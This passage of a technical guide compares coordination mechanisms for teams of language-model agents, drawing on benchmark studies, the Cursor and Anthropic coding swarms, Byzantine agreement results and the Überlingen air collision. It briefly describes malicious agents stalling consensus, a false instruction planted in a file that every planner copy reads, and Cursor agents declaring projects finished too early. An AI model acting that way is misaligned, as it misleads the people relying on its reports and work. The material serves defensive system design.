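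Without any tuning for the particular game, the learned mediator performed as well as middling hand-written ones. It beat the best hand-written mediator with the prompts that suited it best, but transferred poorly to other prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest training future versions on the prompt as well. Until that works, a team that rewords its agents' instructions can't assume that a learned mediator will still help. A written rule such as "X if both delegate, otherwise Y" stays the same when the instructions change and is easy to inspect.

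## Choosing the software that fills the coordinating role

Several kinds of software can act as coordinator. A planning model can assign the work, or the agents can share a lock or task list, elect a leader, or vote. The designer can also leave the coordinator out. These options do different jobs, and some don't choose a strategy.

### A lock prevents collisions but does not choose the plan

A lock is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. Suppose the two storage agents must lock a file before they edit it. Agent A locks the data-reading code and builds it for plan X, while agent B locks the data-writing code and builds it for plan Y. Neither overwrites the other's work, but the service still doesn't run. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a paper on dividing coding work, notes that recent studies have found the same pattern.

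A lock can settle the plan if the agents apply it to the decision instead of the code. For example, the first agent to create a file called "storage-plan" could write its choice there, and every agent would have to read that file before starting. The agents will follow the same plan as long as the file system blocks any attempt to create a second file with that name. But the fastest agent makes the choice, even if another has better evidence.

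A task ledger is a shared list of which agent has claimed each task and which tasks are finished. It stops two agents from doing the same task, but it settles which plan they follow only if the task descriptions name the plan, as in "build the reading code for plan X" rather than "build the reading code".

A vote chooses a plan, but it doesn't divide the work. It is also a poor way to choose between equally good plans. If twenty agents vote at random between two such plans, they split ten to ten about 18% of the time, so they need a tie-breaking rule anyway, and that rule could have chosen the plan without a vote. Voting is more useful when the agents have different evidence.

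The agents can elect one of themselves as leader and agree to follow it. They can do this without discussion if they share a rule, such as choosing the agent with the lowest identifier. This needs no extra model, but the leader has to coordinate as well as do its own share of the work. Choosing the strongest model may be better than choosing by identifier, since o3 and GPT-4.1 mini did better in the maze task when o3 wrote first.

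A planning model reads the whole request, chooses a design and gives each agent a part. It can settle more choices than the other options, but it usually adds the most model calls.

| Coordinator | Information it uses | What it settles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a rule in every prompt | Nothing beyond what each agent already sees | Choices the designer foresaw | Almost nothing |
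| Lock | Who holds each file or task | Who may work on it now | Waiting |
| Task ledger | Who has claimed or finished each task | Who does which task | Reading and updating the list |
| Vote | Every agent's choice | The plan | A ballot from each agent and a rule for ties |
| Elected leader | What one agent knows or hears | The plan and the division of work | Part of that agent's time |
| Planning model | The whole request and the agents' reports | The plan, the division of work and its order | Extra model calls and a possible bottleneck |

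### How the cost grows with the group

If every agent in a group of n talks to every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links. Twenty agents therefore need 190 links, but only 20 if they all talk to a separate hub instead. The difference shrinks in smaller teams, and three agents need three links either way.

The number of messages grows in the same way. If 20 agents each read a reply from each of the others, they read 20 × 19 = 380 replies per round. With a hub, a round takes only 20 reports and 20 instructions, but the hub has to read every report, and the agents may have to wait while it does.

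Adding a layer of planners divides the work of reading agents' reports. Suppose 400 agents report in equal groups to 20 planners, and the planners report to a root planner. No planner reads more than 20 reports, and the group has 420 links, compared with 79,800 if every agent talked to every other.

### A controlled comparison of team structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The researchers, from Google and MIT, revised the paper in 2026 to cover 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of these five structures. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Every structure had the same tools, prompts and limit on total computation, so the agents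 in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

The four kinds of team were:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Central.** An orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and checks what they return.
- **Peer.** The agents discuss the task in rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator assigns the work, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

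The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the six benchmarks and how much three kinds of team raised or lowered it. The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
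| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams also did 39.1% worse on the planning task, where losses across all kinds of team ranged from 39% to 70%. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, central teams did 19.2% worse and independent agents did 1.7% better. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

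The transcripts help explain the difference between finance and planning. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A central team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In the finance task, separate agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

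Central teams averaged 27.7 turns per task and peer teams 26.1, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The central teams' hub did not reduce the number of turns here, perhaps because the main comparisons used no more than four agents. With a fixed budget, more turns also mean less reasoning per turn.

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer teams and 4.4 for central teams. These factors estimate, from execution records, how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Failure rates differed much less. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Central teams failed on 53.7%. An orchestrator that checks the work may stop many errors from spreading, but on average it only brought the team's failure rate down to about that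 of a single agent.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This ceiling comes from a regression in which the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The exact figure is uncertain because the 0.040 could easily be zero or negative. The 0.236 also stops being statistically significant once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. Peer teams still gained on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the other hand, the 45% rule gave the right answer for 94% of the model and benchmark combinations in software issues and command-line work. It is a good reason to try a single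 agent first, but not a fixed limit.

The regression explained about 37% of the variation in performance across configurations not used to fit it (R-squared = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measuring coordination added little. The full version picked the best structure for 87% of such configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, though, and the regression predicted success rates much less accurately on a new benchmark.

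### Coding with a planner, by turns or from a shared list

In Kim and colleagues' test on software issues, one agent could do the whole job. Orchestrators are more useful when two developers make separate requests that affect the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tested an orchestrator that read both requests and gave each to a subagent, but wrote no code itself. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, and the cost relative to one agent doing everything.

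| Arrangement | Success, conflicting changes | Cost | Success, shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |

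The orchestrator did almost as well as a single agent, but it cost much more for conflicting changes. Having the agents take turns cost less and gave similar results. With three open-weight models, taking turns succeeded more often than using an orchestrator, at 60% against 46% for conflicting changes and 71% against 59% for shared interfaces. So with only two agents, an orchestrator is not necessarily better than taking turns.

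The next agent overwrote the earlier agent's work in 15% of hand-offs when it saw only the current code, and in 30% when it could also see the edit history. In the transcripts, agents with the history appeared to compare the earlier edits with their own request, take them for mistakes and replace them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

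*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planner with a task ledger and a shared log. Each agent claims an unclaimed task and posts useful results to the log before it has finished. If it finds a fault in a shared result, it adds a correction that every agent can read. The first agent to start acts as a temporary leader and makes the initial division of work. If it stops before doing so, the next agent takes over.

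On ten long command-line tasks, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents using this system succeeded 85.0% of the time. A single agent and a main agent with subagents each succeeded 71.7% of the time. The pairs took 17.5 minutes on average, compared with 26.9 for the single agent and 20.0 for the main agent with subagents. They cost about half as much as the main agent with subagents, but more than the single agent. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar gain in accuracy, from 81.7% alone to 93.3% in pairs.

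Subagents did especially badly on ten long software tasks, where adding them lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 71.7% to 50.0%. Many runs ended without finished code because the main agent delayed the final version while it waited for subagents. In one command-line task with four agents, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting.

Exclusive claims alone did not produce the speed gains. When Mao and colleagues hid what each agent was working on, pairs were slower than a single agent because the two agents tended to claim overlapping tasks. When agents sent direct messages instead of using the shared log, pairs were only 3% to 9% faster than one agent.

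These results come from ten tasks per benchmark and three runs of each, and accuracy varied a good deal between runs. More importantly, every agent submitted its own complete solution, so two agents that preferred different designs could each still finish a working program. The storage agents' halves have to fit together, so the study doesn't show that a ledger can choose their plan.

### What Cursor and Anthropic tried

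Two companies have written about much larger groups of agents. Neither account describes a controlled experiment, and both companies sell the kind of product they describe, so the accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much a design helps.

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's early attempts to coordinate them. Cursor began with equal agents that chose their own tasks from a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the combined pace of two or three.

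Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The new method reduced collisions but didn't make any agent responsible for the whole project.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor next separated the roles of planner, executor, worker and judge. The planner wrote the full plan, the executor handed out tasks, and the judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries. Cursor then gave the planning to the executor as well. With too many jobs at once, the executor sometimes stopped handing out tasks or declared the project finished too early.

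In the design that replaced it, a root planner divides the goal and can pass part of it to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, uses its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested the task, without talking to other workers. Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system built a web browser over about a week and peaked at roughly 1,000 code submissions an hour. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors to keep up that pace, and recommended a separate clean-up before release.

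The planners then needed coordinating too. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that two planners sometimes built the same concept in different ways without knowing about each other. In other cases, they knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor told planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the work decided the same question. Agents now record decisions in shared design documents, and the code refers back to them. If two documents conflict, a separate agent merges them, and another neutral agent resolves conflicting edits.

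Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. Both used planners and workers, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old system's code also grew to 54 packages, three of which separately handled database queries, while the new system's code had nine. This comparison is fairer than the earlier trials, but Cursor had changed many things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much the design documents contributed.

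The SQLite runs also suggest that a team can save money by using an expensive model only for planning. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, while one with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Both eventually passed every test. In web browsing, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This may be because their cheaper models, such as GPT-5 nano, were too weak for the workers' tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Composer 2.5 performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

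*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project used locks and no planner. An agent locked a task by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each agent usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

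This worked while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. It failed when they tried to compile Linux, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini split the single large task into many smaller ones by using another compiler, GCC, as a reference. A test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved one of those files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

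Over two weeks, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, but it relied on GCC for one step on one of them, and the programs it produced were slow. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests.

Locks may have worked better for Anthropic because each one covered a single task, so an agent that found a task taken could move on to another. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file. The compiler agents also had less to decide together, since Carlini had set part of the design and the tests defined what counted as correct. The companies also used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

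### Matching the coordinator to the problem

It is usually best to start with a single agent if it can do the whole job quickly enough. The table gives suggestions for work that needs several agents. None of these studies compared all the options on the same tasks, so a designer should test a suggested option against a simpler one before adopting it.

| What the agents need to settle | Kind of task | Coordinator to try first |
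|---|---|---|
| Which of several equally good plans to use | The designer knows the options in advance | None; put the same rule in every prompt |
| Which of several equally good plans to use | The options appear during the job | A locked decision file or an elected leader |
| Whether the others will choose the better plan | One owner controls all the agents | None; give every agent the same instruction |
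| Whether the others will choose the better plan | The agents have different owners | A mediator that acts for agents that delegate |
| Which plan will work | The agents have different evidence | A program that pools the evidence or weights their votes |
| Who bears a small private cost | The same choice comes up repeatedly | A rule that alternates, provided no agent gains by breaking it |
| Who does which task | Many separate tasks, each with its own test | A task ledger with one lock per task |
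| How connected parts should fit together | A few agents share an interface | A planner that fixes the interface before work starts |
| How to satisfy conflicting requests | A few agents must change the same code | One agent with both requests, or agents taking turns |
| Both the design and the division of work | Hundreds of agents on one large project | Layers of planners with shared design documents |

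## Testing the coordinator and preparing for its failure

A coordinator is worth having only if the agents do better with it than with a rule they could follow by themselves. Four measures decide this, and a designer should record them separately because each has its own remedy:

- **Availability:** how often the agents can reach the coordinator when they need a plan.
- **Plan quality:** how often the plan works if every agent follows it.
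- **Obedience:** how often the agents follow it.
- **Integrity:** how hard it is for someone to make the coordinator issue a plan that serves their own ends.

### How good the coordinator has to be

Suppose the coordinator's plan earns the storage agents 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, while a default plan, which both agents already know, always earns 8. If the agents can always reach the coordinator and always obey it, they earn 10q on average, so they should use the coordinator only if q is above 0.8.

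Suppose the coordinator is available 98% of the time and the agents earn nothing during outages. They average 0.98 × 10q, which beats the default's 8 only if q is above 0.816. If they use the default during outages instead, they average 0.98 × 10q + 0.02 × 8, and the threshold drops back to 0.8. A good fallback makes short outages almost irrelevant to the decision, as long as both agents switch to it together.

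Disobedience does more damage. Suppose each of n agents independently follows the plan with probability r, and the job earns 0 if any of them doesn't. With 98% availability and no fallback, the coordinator is worth using only if

0.98 × rⁿ × 10q > 8.

| Number of agents | Chance that each follows the plan | Plan quality needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.816 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.850 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.905 |
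| 2 | 90% | No plan is good enough |
| 10 | 98% | 0.999 |

An obedience rate of 98% sounds high, but with ten agents it leaves almost no room for a bad plan.

The risk of manipulation is harder to capture in an average. Suppose the coordinator's plans work 95% of the time, giving the agents an average payoff of 9.5, while a manipulated plan deletes customer data and gives them a payoff of −40. If someone manipulates a fraction m of the jobs, the coordinator beats the default's average of 8 only if 9.5(1 − m) − 40m > 8, which means m must be below about 3%. An attacker will pick the jobs where the most is at stake, so a low rate of trouble in ordinary jobs is not very reassuring.

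### How often the planner is at fault

The quality of a language model coordinator's plans is difficult to measure because a job can fail through a bad plan or through bad work on a good one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They ran four systems, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, that wrote research reports, wrote code, browsed the web and answered questions from retrieved documents. People then read the failed runs and attributed each failure to the orchestrator, for errors in planning or in choosing which executor to call, or to an executor, for errors in using tools.

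The orchestrator accounted for 67.6% of the failures and executors for the rest. Its share was highest, at 79%, in the system that answered questions from documents, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

These figures probably overstate the orchestrator's share. If an executor returns a wrong date and the orchestrator builds on it, a reader who must blame one agent could reasonably choose either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an orchestrator can often work around an executor's mistake, but that doing so adds to its load, and if it later loses track of the task, the failure counts as the orchestrator's. The orchestrator and executors also ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old models, so the split could be quite different with current ones.

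Another of their experiments supports this doubt. They measured the orchestrator's uncertainty about which executor to call next by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that it calls executor i. The entropy is 0 if the orchestrator is certain and 2 if it is evenly divided among four executors. They fitted a curve to this quantity with one part that swings up and down as the orchestrator works out the task and another that grows slowly as its context fills up. When they replaced the executors' outputs with correct ones, the size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. So much of what looked like confusion in the orchestrator came from what the executors had sent it. (The curve itself deserves some caution. It has six adjustable numbers, and the main analysis covers six steps, so a close fit is not surprising.)

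The main benchmark has 679 tasks, which a program built backwards from known answers. For one task, the program took a question about the year the director of *The White Ribbon* was born and turned it into a chain in which one executor recognises the film from its poster, another looks up the director, and a third adds the film to a playlist. Each step has a checkpoint with a known correct result. The orchestrator directed seven executors and could take at most 20 steps.

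| Orchestrator | Tasks completed | Steps correct | Handling of executor errors (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 53.3% | 91.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.1% | 39.3% | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7% | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 60.8% | 97.2 |
| Grok 4 | 24.5% | 42.7% | 90.6 |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 25.1% | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 31.6% | 25.4 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are strong reasoners, yet they completed the fewest tasks in this table. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Reasoning Trap". They attribute it to the long chain of reasoning a model writes before each decision, which leaves less attention for its instructions and the executors' reports. Turning GPT-5's reasoning down from high to low cut its token use by about 69% and raised its step accuracy from 25.1% to 30.2%. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3-Max raised its step accuracy to 41.3%.

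Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and came first, well ahead of GPT-5 even with GPT-5 set to low reasoning. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to use now. The experiment is more useful as a warning against choosing a planner by its score on reasoning tests, and as a reason to try the planner at several reasoning settings.

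The models also rank differently from column to column. Claude got the most steps right but completed fewer tasks than three other models. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 92% on the first step to 22% on the second. A designer should therefore record results for both whole tasks and individual steps, and should rerun some failed tasks with correct executor outputs. If a task then succeeds, better executors or better checking may help more than a better planner.

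### Switching to the default together

A fallback works only if every agent switches to it. Suppose the planner sends "use X" to both storage agents, and the rule tells any agent that hears nothing for a minute to use Y. If agent A receives the message and agent B doesn't, A builds for X and B builds for Y, so they earn 0 even though both followed the rule.

Adding confirmations doesn't remove the risk that a lost message leaves two agents with different choices. Suppose a fixed exchange of messages guaranteed a match, with both agents choosing X if every message arrives and Y if none does. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender chooses X either way. The recipient must then choose X even without that message, so the exchange would work without it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the agents would choose X even if no messages arrived.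 That contradicts the assumption that they choose Y in that case, so no such exchange exists. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

Letting agents wait avoids this problem. The planner can write its plan into a single shared record that accepts only one entry, like the locked decision file in the last section. If the record is still empty when the deadline passes, any agent may write the default there. Agents act only on what they read in the record, and an agent that can't reach it stops.

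With this rule the agents never build for different plans, but they may sometimes build nothing. Engineers call the first property safety and the second failure a loss of liveness. For a database migration, waiting usually does much less harm than a mismatch, but for two cars about to meet in a tunnel, the default should be an action each can take alone, such as braking.

If the planner fails halfway through a job, the agents should fall back on the last recorded plan, and use the default only for jobs that never had a recorded plan. If agent A has already built half the service for X, switching to Y would waste that work and might break it.

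### Preventing two leaders

The shared record can fail too, so engineers usually keep copies of it on several servers, one of which leads. The main danger then is that two servers act as leader at the same time.

Suppose five servers hold the record. Leaders serve numbered terms, each server votes once per term, and a leader needs three votes. Any two groups of three servers share at least one server, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. That server can't vote twice, so two leaders can't win the same term.

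Now suppose that the leader of term 4 freezes, the other servers elect a leader for term 5, and the old leader wakes up and continues to issue instructions. The term numbers prevent any harm in four steps:

1. The servers that voted in term 5 refuse any instruction with a lower number.
2. An instruction counts only once three servers have recorded it.
3. At most two servers could still accept an instruction from term 4, so it never counts.
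4. Before issuing anything new, the leader of term 5 asks its voters what they have recorded and keeps any instruction that may already count.

Before agents follow an instruction from a server that identifies itself as the leader, they have to check that a majority of servers has recorded it. Otherwise, they lose the protection.

This arrangement keeps working if two of its five servers stop. In general, tolerating f stopped servers requires 2f + 1 servers. A designer with two storage agents and one planner doesn't need to build this, since ordinary database software can provide such a record.

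### Coordinators that send different agents different plans

A majority of servers is not enough if one of them sends false or contradictory messages instead of just stopping, whether because of a bug or because someone has taken control of it. Computer scientists call such arbitrary faults Byzantine.

Three participants can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose C sends plan X to A and plan Y to B, and B then tells A that it received Y. C may have sent different plans, or C may have sent X to both and B may be lying. A sees the same messages in both cases, so it can't know whom to trust.

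With a fourth participant, D, one extra round of messages solves the problem. C sends its plan to the other three, each passes what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If C sends X to A and B but Y to D, all three get two reports of X and one of Y, so they all choose X. If C is honest and D lies, A and B each get X from C, X from each other and Y from D, so they still choose X.

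Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, summarise the general results. When every participant can message every other, some method of agreement exists exactly when

N ≥ 3B + 1,

where N is the number of participants and B the number of faulty ones. Exact agreement also takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. If some participants can't message each other directly, every pair also needs more than 2B separate routes between them, so that the faulty ones can't control most of the routes. A designer who wants to survive f arbitrary faults therefore needs more than 3f copies of the coordinator, or four, seven and ten copies for one, two and three faults. Unforgeable signatures can lower these numbers, because A and B could then show each other the two contradictory plans that C had signed.

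### Language models in Byzantine agreement

In 2026, two groups tested whether language-model agents can reach this kind of agreement by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number, explained it to all the others and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if they stopped within 50 rounds, all honest agents had settled on the same number, and at least one honest agent had started with that number. The task gave no agent a reason to prefer one number over another.

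Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all the agents were honest.

Adding one malicious agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents usually ran out of time before agreeing and rarely settled on a bad number, so the attack harmed liveness rather than safety.

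A one-line program that adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round would have won every game that had no faulty agents. The models tested were small, and larger ones would probably do better. But there seems to be little reason to use a language model of any size for this step, because the agents can make the proposals and ordinary code can choose among them.

Anand and Pappas found that a little ordinary code helps a lot. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and had to agree on a number from 0 to 50. In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven malicious ones. In one set of ten trials, the agents agreed 70% of the time with no malicious agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six malicious agents, they failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

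The researchers then added a filter that sorts the proposals and discards the B lowest and B highest before they reach the model. With B = 1, for instance, the proposals 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 become 20, 21 and 22. The filter raised agreement to about 100%. It can work even when B isn't the exact number of attackers. When it discarded six proposals from each end, the agents reached agreement in all ten trials with zero, two and four malicious agents.

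The attackers in this experiment were easy to stop because they pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. A malicious agent that proposed numbers among the honest ones could get past it. The filter also works only for choices with a natural order. Storage plans have no highest or lowest, and a midpoint between two database designs may not be a working design.

### Copies that make the same mistake

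All these counts assume that faults are independent, but copies of one planning model don't fail independently. Suppose a planner chooses a bad plan 10% of the time. By the same calculation as for the three speed tests, a majority of three independent planners is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%.

Real copies probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that every copy makes the same mistake on 5% of jobs, and that each also errs independently on some of the other jobs, for a total error rate of 10% per copy. A majority vote of three copies is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and even a hundred copies would not bring the rate below 5%.

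An attacker can exploit this by hiding a false instruction in a file that every copy reads. All of the copies may follow it, and having more than 3f copies then gives no protection because more than f of them are faulty. Replication therefore helps mainly with outages. Catching bad plans requires a different check, such as a test suite, a person, or a model from another developer that works from different sources. Different models can also make the same mistakes, so a designer should measure how often they fail on the same job before treating them as independent.

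### Replacing the mediator with messages

If nobody trusts a single mediator, the agents may be able to do its work themselves. This is easy when they share one payoff and have nothing to hide. Each agent sends its test result to all the others, then applies the same published rule to the results. Byzantine agreement ensures that they all hold the same set of results.

The agents need more elaborate methods when their reports must stay private. Suppose three agents want to count their votes for plan X without revealing them. Each agent records its vote as 1 for yes or 0 for no, then splits it into three random numbers whose sum leaves the vote as the remainder when divided by 11.

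| | Kept by or sent to A | Kept by or sent to B | Kept by or sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A votes 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B votes 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C votes 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum, after removing elevens | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Each agent announces only the sum of the numbers it holds. The announcements 2, 10 and 1 add up to 13, and subtracting 11 leaves 2, so two agents voted for X. No one can infer an agent's vote from any individual number. More advanced versions can do any calculation a mediator could and give each agent only its own recommendation.

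This simple version fails if an agent announces a false sum. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern showed when agents can replace a mediator by exchanging messages, even if some of them cheat. Let k be the number of agents that might collude for their own gain and t the number that might behave arbitrarily. If there are more than 3k + 3t agents in total, they can replace the mediator without having to know each other's payoffs, provided each pair has a private channel and messages arrive in predictable rounds.

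A group therefore needs at least four agents to tolerate one selfish agent, and at least seven to tolerate one selfish agent plus one faulty one. Smaller groups need extra conditions, such as cryptography or a way for the others to punish a cheat. The general result does not cover two companies with one agent each.

Messages also can't replace a mediator that acts for agents that delegate to it, because each agent is still free to choose its own action after the last message. They can reproduce a mediator that only gives advice.

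### Checking that the coordinator is honest

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue that research on cooperation between AI agents too often assumes a trustworthy mediator. Most of them work for organisations that build or invest in blockchain systems, so they have an interest in decentralised alternatives, but their examples come from real markets. A mediator that sees everyone's plans first can use them for its own profit. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bids of 100 and 60 should produce a price of 60. An auctioneer who sees those bids can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99 instead. Agents may also bribe a mediator to misreport, or flood its network so that their rivals' messages never reach it.

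Cryptographic commitments prevent some of this. To commit to a choice, an agent combines it with a long random string and publishes a fingerprint of the result, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The others can't read the choice until the agent reveals it along with the string, and anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to check that the choice hasn't changed. If the bidders in the auction commit this way and the auctioneer accepts no bid after the first one is opened, a fake bid can no longer depend on what the others offered.

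Two companies can toss a fair coin in the same way, for example to choose between the two message formats in the earlier example, where company 1 prefers free-form language:

1. Company 1 tosses a coin in private and publishes a commitment to the result.
2. Company 2 tosses its own coin and announces the result.
3. Company 1 reveals its toss.
4. They use free-form language if the two tosses match and the structured format if they don't.

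Neither company can control the outcome as long as the other's toss is fair. But company 1 learns the result before company 2 does and might refuse to reveal its toss if it dislikes the result. The companies should agree that both will use the structured format if company 1 refuses, so that it gains nothing by refusing.

A single coordinator can use a verifiable random function to draw lots that others can check. The function takes a secret key and a job number and produces a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to confirm that the coordinator didn't pick the number itself. The coordinator has to publish the public key before it knows the job number, or it could try many keys and keep the one that gives the result it prefers.

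Proving that a whole planning model ran correctly is much harder. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs made a model the size of GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower, and today's planners are vastly larger. Watching the coordinator and penalising it for cheating takes less computation, but this works poorly if one successful fraud can earn more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from such an exploit.

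None of these tools can check whether a report was true in the first place, so an agent can commit to a false test result as firmly as to a real one.

### Two coordinators over Lake Constance

Pilots have used automatic coordinators for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is an onboard unit that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the unit warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an instruction at 35 seconds. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units communicate and give opposite instructions, one to climb and one to descend. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and without asking a controller.

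This solves the tunnel problem, where two players must do different things and neither has an obvious claim to go first. The units break the tie, and each crew needs to know only its own part. A crew that turns the wrong way can make things worse than if neither crew had moved.

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft flew towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. One was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance unit (TCAS).

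| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
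| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

| | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's plan | Descend | Stay level |
| The TCAS plan | Climb | Descend |
| What the crews did | Descend | Descend |

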